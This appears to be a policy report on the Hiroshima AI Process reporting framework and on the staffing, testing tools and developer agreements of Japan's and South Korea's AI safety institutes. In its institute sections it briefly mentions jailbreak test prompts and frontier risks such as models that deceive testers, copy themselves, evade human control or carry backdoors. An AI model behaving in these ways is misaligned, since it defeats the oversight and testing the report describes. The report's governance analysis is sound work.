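Companies' disclosures under the Hiroshima AI Process are mainly answers to a questionnaire run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Several leading American developers have filled it in, as have eleven Japanese companies, none of which signed the Seoul commitments. The OECD publishes the answers in full but doesn't check whether they are true.

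### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. That December its digital ministers adopted a package containing two voluntary texts, a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). The principles are for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code is for developers only, and its 11 actions include reducing risks, reporting publicly, labelling AI-generated content and developing technical standards.

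Under the first action of the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, developers should look for frontier risks, such as models that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, have offensive cyber capabilities, or copy themselves. Japan's AI Promotion Act mentions none of these, so the code is a better guide to what Japan has endorsed on severe risks.

In March 2024 the G7 committed to monitoring how companies applied the code and asked the OECD to find a way to do this, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations from 10 countries that summer and opened the final version on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. It announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI and Salesforce had helped develop the questionnaire and promised to take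 part in the first round.

### What a company files and what the OECD checks

A company answers 39 open questions in seven sections:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and securing information
3. reporting publicly on advanced AI systems
4. internal governance and incidents
5. labelling AI-generated content
6. research on safety and on risks to society
7. benefits for people and the world

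Answers to several of the questions could reveal a lot about frontier models. Companies explain how they classify "unreasonable risks", how they test whether a system is ready to leave development, how they protect unreleased model weights, and whether they share information about incidents. But none of the 39 questions mentions weapons or loss of control, and none is about the level of danger at which a company would stop. A developer can therefore complete the form without discussing the dangers listed under the code's first action.

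The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a company to answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and file again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the company is in an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but they don't assess the substance of the answers. The company's name and logo then appear under the "HAIP Brand", although the OECD warns that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

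The OECD may remove a company from the brand page if it learns that the company gave false information or acted inconsistently with its report. Its staff don't verify reports, so they would probably hear about such problems only from someone else, such as a journalist, a competitor or a former employee.

To be eligible, an organisation must come from an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (a related intergovernmental group), or a country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China appears to be in none of these groups, which would make its developers ineligible.

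### Who has filed

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 30 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Others | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

All the growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026. The total outside France was 25 in both years. The French newcomers include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers.

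Bogen and colleagues classified the first 24 organisations by size. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten. Only five of the 2025 filers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed the Seoul commitments. The Japanese filers were mainly telecoms companies (NTT, KDDI and SoftBank) and electronics and IT companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC), along with the online retailer Rakuten and two AI specialists, ABEJA and Preferred Networks.

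Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed again in 2026, and Google appears to have done so too. Cohere, another Seoul signatory, joined them. Meta and xAI have never filed. Mistral AI was one of more than 50 organisations that pledged in May 2026 to complete a report, according to the OECD (2026), but it had not published one by the end of November. Six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories have filed at least once.

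Naver and Samsung, the two Korean companies that have made commitments on severe risks, have not filed reports under the Hiroshima framework. The only Korean organisation to file in 2025 was Fayston Preparatory School, which answered the same questions as OpenAI and filed again in 2026. A second Korean organisation, By My Side Labs, filed that November.

Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not filed again by 30 November, more than a year after their previous reports. They include Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA, which had all pledged in May to file again. Their old reports were still on the OECD's list. The pilot rules require a yearly report, but in its May 2026 press release the OECD (2026) only invited companies to update theirs each year.

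### What NTT and Anthropic wrote

NTT, Japan's largest telecoms group, filed its 12-page *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* in April 2025. The report mostly describes services that combine existing language models with a customer's documents. NTT assigns each project one of three risk levels (prohibited, high or limited) based on its use. It seeks outside red teams for language models that the general public will use, while its own staff check systems built for particular organisations. It tests for hallucinations and other problems, and checks that a model's outputs don't become biased when details such as gender, age or race change.

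NTT's account has little bearing on frontier risk. It does not mention weapons or loss of control, and it sets no capability threshold. NTT's main work on cyberattacks is research into defences. The account is reasonable for a company that builds services on other people's models, and many customers would find it useful.

Most of the answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) only refer readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its own website. Anthropic mentions its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for severe risks, and says that all staff learn about it when they join. But the filing doesn't explain which capabilities the policy covers or what happens when a model has them. Anthropic can also change the linked pages, so the OECD's copy of the filing is a poor record of what the company claimed in April 2025.

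The detail is available elsewhere. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, part of the hub, lists the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and the Seoul AI Business Pledge together under the same safety measures. This is efficient, but it suggests that Anthropic disclosed little in the questionnaire that it wasn't already publishing.

OpenAI included more in the form itself. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) begins by explaining that the company tracks several categories of risk, scores its models' capabilities in each, and requires safeguards for any model that scores "High". That score is a capability threshold of the kind the companies promised at Seoul. OpenAI took it from its own Preparedness Framework, and the questionnaire did not require one.

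NTT keeps internal records of incidents and their causes. It planned to share cases at meetings within the group, and says it shares information with government, industry and universities "as appropriate". Anthropic cites an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. Neither company gives a deadline for telling a government about an accident, so Japan could still learn of one late.

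### How much the published reports reveal

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), the OECD's own analysis, examines the first 20 reports. According to the OECD's summary, the companies' ways of identifying risks varied as much as the risks that concerned them. The summary also describes a "cultural shift towards voluntary transparency", but the evidence is too weak for that conclusion because the sample contained only companies that had volunteered, nobody had verified their answers, and the OECD was assessing a scheme that it runs.

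Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, attributed some of the variation to the loose format and noted that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on their governance. NTT's voluntary report, for example, uses definitions of risk based on the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, and on Japan's business guidelines.

Bogen and her colleagues, who work mostly at two Washington think tanks, read 24 reports, received 110 responses to a survey and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ranged from 9 pages to 60 pages, the length of Microsoft's. About a third, including Anthropic's, relied heavily on links. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight answered as developers and six as deployers, meaning companies that put AI into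 use. These differences make it hard to compare two companies' answers and see which is more careful.

Bogen and colleagues still found the exercise worthwhile. Filling in the form helped companies with immature processes improve them, and made larger companies coordinate their departments. They recommend more verification and a clearer idea of who the reports are for. Companies may resist verification, however. Bogen and colleagues describe a University of Tokyo study in which researchers interviewed 11 participating organisations, most of them Japanese, and met objections to a proposal to score or rank the reports.

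The companies' motives help explain this. According to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, some see the report as a diplomatic signal that they follow global norms, while others see it as proof that they are ready for future regulation or as information for business clients. Publishing a report serves all these purposes, but a low score would undermine them.

### The Friends Group and expansion in 2026

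Governments outside the G7 can support the process through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. The group first met in person on 27 and 28 February 2025 and included 57 countries and one region by January 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by CAIDP, an American non-profit that works on AI policy. A Partners' Community of international organisations and companies launched at that meeting with 16 members and had grown to 27 by January 2026. The partners help governments apply the principles and encourage developers to report. Governments in the Friends Group endorse principles, so the group's size is weak evidence of how companies in those countries behave.

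At the Seoul summit, Yoon and the other leaders reaffirmed their support for the Hiroshima code, and Korean companies can file because South Korea is in the OECD. Only two have filed in two years, both of them small. The Korean government has focused on its own law, under which covered developers would report to MSIT anyway, and Naver and Samsung have little to gain from filing another report.

Japan has worked harder to recruit companies. At a University of Tokyo event in November 2025, a speaker said that the strategy of making the framework a global standard was shared beyond Japan, and that the growing number of Japanese participants had been praised at an OECD meeting (University of Tokyo, 2026). In the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026), published in January 2026, NTT describes its work on the OECD task force that designed the questionnaire. In February, the Ministry of Internal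 Affairs and Communications co-hosted a session on the framework in New Delhi with the OECD, Infosys and Microsoft (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*). In July, the government promised in the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) that Japan "will take the lead" in developing international AI governance.

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026. Model developers, application developers and deployers can now focus on the questions relevant to them, and the OECD says it has updated the form to account for AI agents. It especially wants small and medium-sized companies to take part, and says the changes extend the framework "beyond large model developers".

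This is a sensible way to spread good habits through the economy, but it does less for frontier risk. *From black box AI to operational AI transparency*, an opinion article on the OECD's website, suggested drawing on the results of frontier evaluations and on progress with safety thresholds. The OECD's list of changes mentions neither. The next analysis will cover reports submitted by 1 September 2026, and a larger share of them will come from companies that only use AI.

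### The framework beside the Seoul commitments

| | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima reporting framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 20 AI companies, none Japanese | Any organisation in an eligible country that develops or uses advanced AI |
| What a company publishes | Its own framework for severe risks | Answers to 39 questions |
| Thresholds | The company must set levels of intolerable risk | None required |
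| If safeguards are inadequate | No development or deployment | No consequence |
| Updates | First framework due by the Paris summit | A new report every year |
| Official checks | None | Eligibility, completeness and working links |

There is a decent case that Japan has shown steady leadership here. It began the process before the Seoul summit and continued with it after American policy changed in 2025. It gets Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft to answer the same questions every year, although it has no legal power to make them. Yearly reporting is an improvement on the Seoul commitments, under which a company could publish one framework and never update it. The Hiroshima code of conduct also covers much the same dangers as the Seoul ministers' statement.

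But developers decide how much of this reaches the public. A company that answered every question could appear under the brand even if it reported having no thresholds and no outside testing. For companies such as NTT and Rakuten, the framework is an easy way to show clients that they take AI governance seriously. This use is legitimate, but it makes a rising number of Japanese reports poor evidence of Japanese concern about frontier risk.

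Japan's work on the framework increased in 2025 and 2026, which suggests that it did not retreat. There is weaker evidence that Japan kept the Seoul agenda in another form, because the framework reaches many of the same developers but covers the severe harms only when a developer chooses to write about them. If the framework added a question on weapons and another on stopping conditions, frontier developers could respond with almost no extra work, because they should already have the answers.

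The framework also does not cover developers that choose not to take part. When the Japanese government complained to X about Grok in January 2026, it had no Hiroshima report from xAI to consult.

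## What the two safety institutes can test

The OECD doesn't check what developers report, so an official in Tokyo or Seoul who wanted an independent view of a frontier model would have to turn to the national AI safety institute, J-AISI in Japan or K-AISI in South Korea. Neither institute is a regulator, and by late November 2026 neither appeared to have tested a frontier model before its release. Most of J-AISI's published work, and much of the testing the two institutes have done with others, concerns false, biased, harmful or insecure output from AI products.

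### Legal basis and powers

Prime Minister Kishida asked for J-AISI in December 2023, and it opened in February 2024, before the AI Promotion Act was passed. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that works on cybersecurity and digital skills, houses the secretariat. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets policy, and twelve ministries and agencies and five technical bodies take part, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). The director, Murakami Akiko, is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo Holdings.

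The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes J-AISI as a "virtual organization" whose staff work under several information policies and whose layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. Frontier testing would make these problems worse, because a developer sharing an unreleased model will want to know exactly who can see it.

K-AISI opened on 27 November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state body. Kim Myuhng-Ju was still its director when ZDNet Korea interviewed him a week before its second anniversary. K-AISI has a firmer legal basis than J-AISI because the AI Basic Act provides for it. But none of its tasks under the Act lets it demand a model, inspect a company or stop a release.

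Both governments also want their institute to help industry. Kim describes the South Korean institute as a "Sherpa" for companies. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a 7 April paper on strengthening J-AISI, states that the purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The institute is to help trustworthy products spread, make Japanese industry more competitive through international standards, and help prevent events that threaten national security, including harm to people's lives and property.

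### Japan's plan for 200 staff

The Cabinet Office compared J-AISI with its British and American counterparts and concluded that it had overwhelmingly fewer people and less money.

| | J-AISI | K-AISI | UK AI Security Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opened | February 2024 | November 2024 | November 2023 |
| Staff | 31 in April 2026, including people shared with other bodies | 6 technical evaluators in September 2026 | More than 200, about 90 of them specialists |
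| Money | 380 million yen in the 2024 supplementary budget, 8.8 billion yen in the 2025 one | A share of less than 30 billion won planned for all AI safety and trust work in 2027 | £100 million at the start, £120 million more announced in October 2026 |
| Tests frontier models before release | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes |

Some of the 31 people at J-AISI also hold posts at the IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute, so fewer than 31 work full time on AI safety. The British and Japanese budgets are hard to compare directly, because Britain's £100 million was for setting up its institute, while Japan's 380 million yen came from a single supplementary budget.

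Since late 2025 the Japanese government has promised to close the gap. The draft of the first AI Basic Plan called for J-AISI to "immediately" double its staff of roughly 30 (Asia News Network, *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*, 2025). On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae told her ministers to aim for 200 people, on a par with Britain, drawn from every ministry, from industry and from universities.

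Under the Cabinet Office's April 2026 roadmap, J-AISI would reach 60 staff in the fiscal year ending March 2027 and 100 in the fiscal year ending March 2029. The 100 staff would be half the number the prime minister asked for, and Britain may have reached its own target of 300 by then.

J-AISI's funding has grown faster than its staff. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 gave its expansion 8.8 billion yen (roughly £44 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used), about 23 times the previous year's figure and a large sum for a staff of 30. J-AISI is to spend it on checking the safety of AI output in Japanese, on guidelines and checking tools for AI agents, and on research into robots that work alongside people. One item directly concerns frontier AI. It is a study of how to evaluate such models before release, with a view to building a dedicated test environment.

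However, a supplementary budget does not guarantee money the following year. The governing LDP had asked for stable annual grants and for the Cabinet Office to share control of J-AISI. In April officials were still considering both requests, and the second requires a change in the law.

J-AISI also struggles to hire, which it blames on a shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil service pay. The LDP wanted to let it pay more. To staff it faster, the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend J-AISI about 13 officials for one or two years. Five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification for particular industries, and three on AI security and national security. The others would handle administration, foreign contacts and a survey of how people use AI. None of these posts was for testing models, though J-AISI was recruiting researchers separately.

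By July 2026 J-AISI had reorganised its six teams into three, one of which handles evaluation and research. That month the Cabinet's second Basic Plan called for closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers to expand the institute's capabilities substantially, according to The Nation's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*. J-AISI does not appear to have published a headcount since the spring, so whether it is on course for 60 staff is unclear.

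The British institute is also growing. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### South Korea's six evaluators

K-AISI is even weaker as a testing body. Only six of its staff do technical evaluation, against 200 at the British institute and 34 at the American one, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). The British number is misleading because 200 is roughly the institute's whole staff. The Cabinet Office counts about 90 British specialists, which makes the gap about fifteen to one. Edaily also reported that K-AISI had much less money and computing power than its counterparts in Britain, the United States and Japan. The comparison with Japan is the most telling, given how the Japanese government describes its own institute.

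The 2027 budget plan will not change much. The science ministry intends to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, 224 times what it intends to spend on AI safety and trust (less than 30 billion won, or about 20 million dollars). Park (2026), *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports these figures, which Lee Ju-hee, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, obtained from the ministry.

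The absolute amount is more worrying than the ratio, which alone is weak evidence because data centres cost far more than testers in any country. The amount covers everything the ministry counts as AI safety and trust, and K-AISI is only one part. K-AISI could test much more with a few dozen more engineers and a small fraction of the 50,000 advanced chips the government wants.

Judging by staff and money, the two countries differ. Japan's institute started with too little and then received a large increase, partly for frontier models. South Korea's institute seems never to have had the means to test a frontier model thoroughly, which looks more like weak commitment from the start than a retreat.

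### What the guides and test tools measure

J-AISI has published a lot for its size. Its two main texts are a guide to what to evaluate in an AI system and a guide to red-teaming one. In March 2025 it revised both and added detailed procedures, drawn from a trial on a prototype system, to the red-teaming guide. It has also published a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, a guide to responding to AI incidents, and handbooks on data quality and the role of chief AI officer.

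Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) lists the evaluation guide's ten headings. Most concern the quality and fairness of an ordinary product: misinformation, bias, privacy, explainability, robustness to unusual inputs, data quality and whether outsiders can verify the system. Another covers security against leaks and malicious manipulation. Two come closer to frontier risk. One covers whether the developer can control harmful output, including information about terrorism and crime, and the other covers high-risk and unintended uses.

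A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent passes a test of harmful output, but the refusal doesn't show whether the model has the knowledge or how much work it would take to extract it. To measure the dangerous capability itself, testers can switch off the safeguards and set the model problems that only an expert could solve. None of the ten headings calls for this kind of measurement. They also don't cover a model that deceives its testers, copies itself or evades human control, which the ministers at Seoul had listed as a severe risk.

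In September 2025 J-AISI released a free test tool based on the two guides, along with its source code and data sets. A company can run the tool on its own system or adapt it. J-AISI's status report describes the tool as J-AISI's own work, but the Cabinet Office, apparently describing the same tool, says J-AISI paid NEC and others to build software that automatically checks for harmful output, then published it under its own name.

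A task force including NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and Microsoft tried the tool and discussed what companies needed from it. Members complained that nobody had set thresholds for a passing result, which left staff unsure whether to approve a product. Ministers left a similar problem unsolved after Seoul, though the companies were thinking about products such as customer-service chatbots.

The Cabinet Office concluded that J-AISI lacked the staff and research capacity to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. It said J-AISI had not looked for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) or tested whether a model might malfunction on purpose or steer people's opinions, and so had produced only guides for companies. The officials were asking for more staff, which gave them a reason to overstate the problem, but J-AISI's own report supports their main point because it lists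 in-house evaluation as something to develop in future.

The April roadmap would change this. J-AISI is to build a test environment and then evaluate frontier models for misuse, including help with making chemical and biological weapons. The roadmap lists these tests on the same line as tests for deepfakes and copyright infringement, and does not mention loss of control. Still, it is a concrete domestic plan to test for one of the two severe risks in the Seoul ministers' statement.

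K-AISI has described its method more fully than its results. According to Kim's slides, the institute tests a model separately for each risk, then experts and automated tools combine the results into a safety report. Part of the report is public and part is confidential, and the institute recommends improvements to the company. Kim's list of risks includes loss of control and mass-casualty weapons, which makes his framework wider than J-AISI's ten headings, but six evaluators cannot cover much of it.

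### The joint exercises

The international network's joint testing exercises give both institutes practice they would struggle to get alone. Japan leads this work, according to the Cabinet Office.

In the second exercise, led by Singapore's institute, the members tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, including Japanese and Korean. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Another AI model and human reviewers both graded the answers. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm, and the AI grader's reliability varied by language. The network published the detailed report in June 2025.

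This result is useful to Japan and South Korea because a model that its developers tested mainly in English may be easier to misuse in Japanese or Korean, and few foreign testers would notice. But the prompts tested whether the models would refuse, both models were already public, and neither was at the frontier by then. The exercise was mainly about improving methods.

K-AISI's capture-the-flag hacking test counts as a dangerous-capability test because a model that can break into a practice system might help an attacker break into a real one. It is the clearest case of either institute working on a frontier risk, but it covers only cyberattacks, and practice systems are usually much easier to break into than a well-defended network.

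The two institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with about 30 participants (Akinai 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). The Korean side presented its work on evaluating models and red-teaming multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. Sharing methods makes sense because both institutes are small and face similar problems, and they could have started sooner.

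### Agreements with developers

J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Takaichi. They agreed to share information and good practice on evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks for measuring capabilities and risks, and exchange views on trends in AI. The Cabinet Office's summary does not mention access to unreleased models. In the same paper, officials write that the American institute has agreements on pre-release testing with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the British one has privileged access to leading models.

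K-AISI signed a memorandum with OpenAI in June 2026. They plan to prepare a global framework for evaluating AI security and to exchange technical information for a test framework that reflects the Korean language and society, according to Prokerala's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). They left the details to a later working meeting. OpenAI already had agreements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. J-AISI's status report of March 2026 lists a memorandum with Anthropic but none with OpenAI, so the Japanese agreement with OpenAI probably dates from that spring.

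Only K-AISI has a publicly described agreement to test models before release, and it is with a Korean company. On 28 September 2026 Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, agreed to let K-AISI evaluate its language models before and after deployment, Newspim reported. The two plan to extend the work to multimodal models and AI agents, and then to build test tools together. Kakao supplies the models and infrastructure, and K-AISI evaluates the models. They had already tested one model, Kanana-1.5-9.8B, together in 2025.

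At Seoul, ministers accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models developed in their countries, and the Kakao agreement roughly fits that description. But Kanana-1.5-9.8B is very small by frontier standards, with 9.8 billion parameters judging by its name. The terms also favor the developer, because Kakao and K-AISI review the results together and negotiate how much to publish, which would give Kakao a say in whether customers learned of any embarrassing findings.

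There is a decent argument for Japan and South Korea to leave pre-release testing of frontier models to Britain and the United States, but it depends on British and American testers sharing what they find. Those testers already do this work, developers will not want to hand every new model to a dozen governments, and Japan and South Korea can add more by testing in their own languages. But the testers may not be able to share results that a developer gave them in confidence, and they may not look for the weaknesses that matter most in Japan or South Korea. The LDP seems to have concluded that relying on them is not enough. In December 2025 it asked for J-AISI to become a body that developers around the world commission to evaluate frontier models before they announce them.

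### What a bad result could lead to

If K-AISI found that a popular foreign chatbot gave real help with making a pathogen, the institute could recommend changes to the developer and tell MSIT. But the developer would have breached the AI Basic Act only if Article 32 covered it and it had neglected its duty.

K-AISI, whose legal tasks include supporting Article 32, could still give officials evidence that a model meets the article's risk condition. MSIT would then have to decide whether the danger justified an exception to the grace period.

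Japan's Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to provide technical support for the government's studies under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act. Its examples are deepfakes, infringement of intellectual property, misinformation, and discrimination in education and hiring; it does not mention weapons. It also wants J-AISI to give the authorities and others concerned technical information that would help keep high-risk products off the market. As the law stands, nobody could force a developer to act on that information.

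That may change. On 11 November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group reviewing the Act discussed a draft that would require developers of AI above a certain level of performance to take safety measures and report to the government. Officials could issue recommendations and then orders backed by penalties, according to the online news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. A week later the group presented an outline aimed at high-performance AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The rules would cover foreign companies, and the site reports that penalties would apply only to companies that ignored a reporting requirement or an order.

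The outline is not yet a bill, and parliament could weaken or reject it. If it became law, it would impose the duty that LDP volunteers proposed in February 2024 for the most dangerous models, but would cover a narrower list of harms. Officials would need somebody to judge which models were capable enough to be covered and whether a developer's safeguards worked. J-AISI is the obvious candidate, but in April the Cabinet Office said the institute could not yet evaluate a model by itself.

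## Why the two institutes kept the word "safety"

Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, the United States did the same in June, and the international network followed in December. J-AISI and K-AISI kept the word. Neither government appears to have publicly explained why, so any account of their reasons is partly inference.

### The British and American changes

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that works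 with the interior ministry. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

People disagreed about how much the renaming changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate of November 2023. The remit did narrow, at least on paper. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of parliament's science committee ten days later that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias.

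But in the same letter he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from human attackers, and that Britain could not afford to ignore them. In July 2025 the renamed institute and its Canadian counterpart announced a fund of about 3 billion yen for research on keeping AI under human control, according to Japan's Cabinet Office.

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. CAISI stayed inside NIST, the government's standards agency, and still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity,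 biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses rival countries' AI, including for backdoors, and is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its task list does not mention loss of control.

An American advocacy group welcomed these changes as a continuation of the institute's core mission (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The weapons and cyber tests do continue that mission, but lobbying against other countries' rules is a different job, and it could target laws such as South Korea's AI Basic Act.

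### The network's new name

The founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), dated 21 November 2024, built on the annex that Japan and South Korea had signed in Seoul and described the network's members as bodies that aim to "advance AI safety". When the members met in Vancouver eight months later, the United States wanted to replace "Safety" in the name with "Standards" and Britain wanted to replace it with "Security", while Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted no change, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*.

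The best evidence that Tokyo and Seoul cared about the word is a single trade-press report that they opposed dropping it. The report gives no reasons for their opposition and wrongly places the Paris summit in May. However, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025) also reported British-led calls to drop the old label.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and settled on the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's "evolving priorities" and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The new name looks like a compromise because it contains neither the American word nor the British one, though no member has called it that. Kim Myuhng-Ju, K-AISI's director,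 told Yoo that the main aim was to realign the group's priorities with rapid changes in AI. He did not object in public, whatever his government had argued in July.

The renamed network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists contributions from the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. Singapore and Canada also kept the word "safety", so Japan and South Korea are less unusual than they seem when compared only with the UK and the US.

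### No proposal to rename either institute

K-AISI still had its name in late 2026. Financial News used it in September when reporting Kim's speech at a conference the newspaper hosted with MSIT, and ZDNet Korea used it in an interview with him on 19 November. Nobody seems to have publicly proposed renaming the institute.

The clearest evidence for Japan is the Cabinet Office's April 2026 paper on strengthening J-AISI, which gives the official names as *AI Sēfuti Insutityūto* and Japan AI Safety Institute and proposes no others. There is no sign that the names have changed since.

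That paper would have been a natural place to suggest a new name, because the officials were rewriting the institute's purpose and had studied what other countries had done. They devoted a page to the renamings abroad, under a heading about a shift of emphasis to "security" and "standards". They thought Britain had moved from issues such as the transparency and reliability of models towards their use in attacks and crime, and that the United States had moved towards competitiveness and national security.

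The governing LDP had not asked for a new name either when it urged the government to strengthen J-AISI in December 2025.

### Law and language

Article 12 of the AI Basic Act names K-AISI, so changing the institute's official Korean name would take an amendment. Lawmakers would probably have to rewrite the article's definition of "AI safety" too. That definition, as Kim quotes it in his 2025 slides, covers protection from harm and the basis for trust in a society that uses AI. The National Assembly passed this wording seven weeks before Kyle's announcement, when "safety" was still the usual term in London and Washington.

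The law is only a small obstacle to renaming the Korean institute. The Assembly amended the Act in December 2025, and in September 2026 a subcommittee of its science committee approved another amendment, on training data. Lawmakers who wanted a new name could have added it to either. MSIT could probably have changed the English name without an amendment, since the Act fixes only the Korean one. Legal obstacles also don't explain Japan's choice, because the government set up J-AISI before the AI Promotion Act existed and could presumably rename it by an administrative decision.

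Language is another possible reason. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, claimed that English is one of the few languages to separate safety from security, citing Chinese, in which *ānquán* means both. But Korean also separates the two, with *anjeon* for safety, *boan* for the security of systems and information, and *anbo* for national security.

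Kim put all three terms on one slide, where he treated safety as the state in which the public is protected and seems to have linked *boan* to the causes of risk and *anbo* to how far the effects reach. A Korean minister copying Kyle would have had to choose between two words, each narrower than the English "security". *Boan* makes people think of hacking, and *anbo* of soldiers and spies. Under the government's AI plan, the intelligence service is already responsible for the weapons risk, so an institute with *anbo* in its name might have seemed to be taking over that service's work. This is an inference from the words and the plan, and Kim has not given it as a reason.

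Japanese has its own word for safety, *anzen*, which is also part of the term for national security, *anzen hoshō*. J-AISI's name instead uses *sēfuti*, the English word spelled in Japanese script. A loanword may have fewer associations for Japanese readers and so attract less argument. But Japan could have borrowed "security" just as easily. *Sekyuriti* is an everyday loanword, and the Cabinet Office used both loanwords when it said J-AISI should evaluate AI for security as well as safety. Britain's institute kept the initials AISI when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name.

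Language may have made a change less attractive in South Korea. It is a poor explanation for Japan.

### Party politics and standing abroad

The US institute's name changed with the administration. MacKenzie noted in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* that the British change came just after Vice President JD Vance criticised AI safety efforts in Paris. When they announced the new names, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attacked censorship and the British government ruled out work on free speech.

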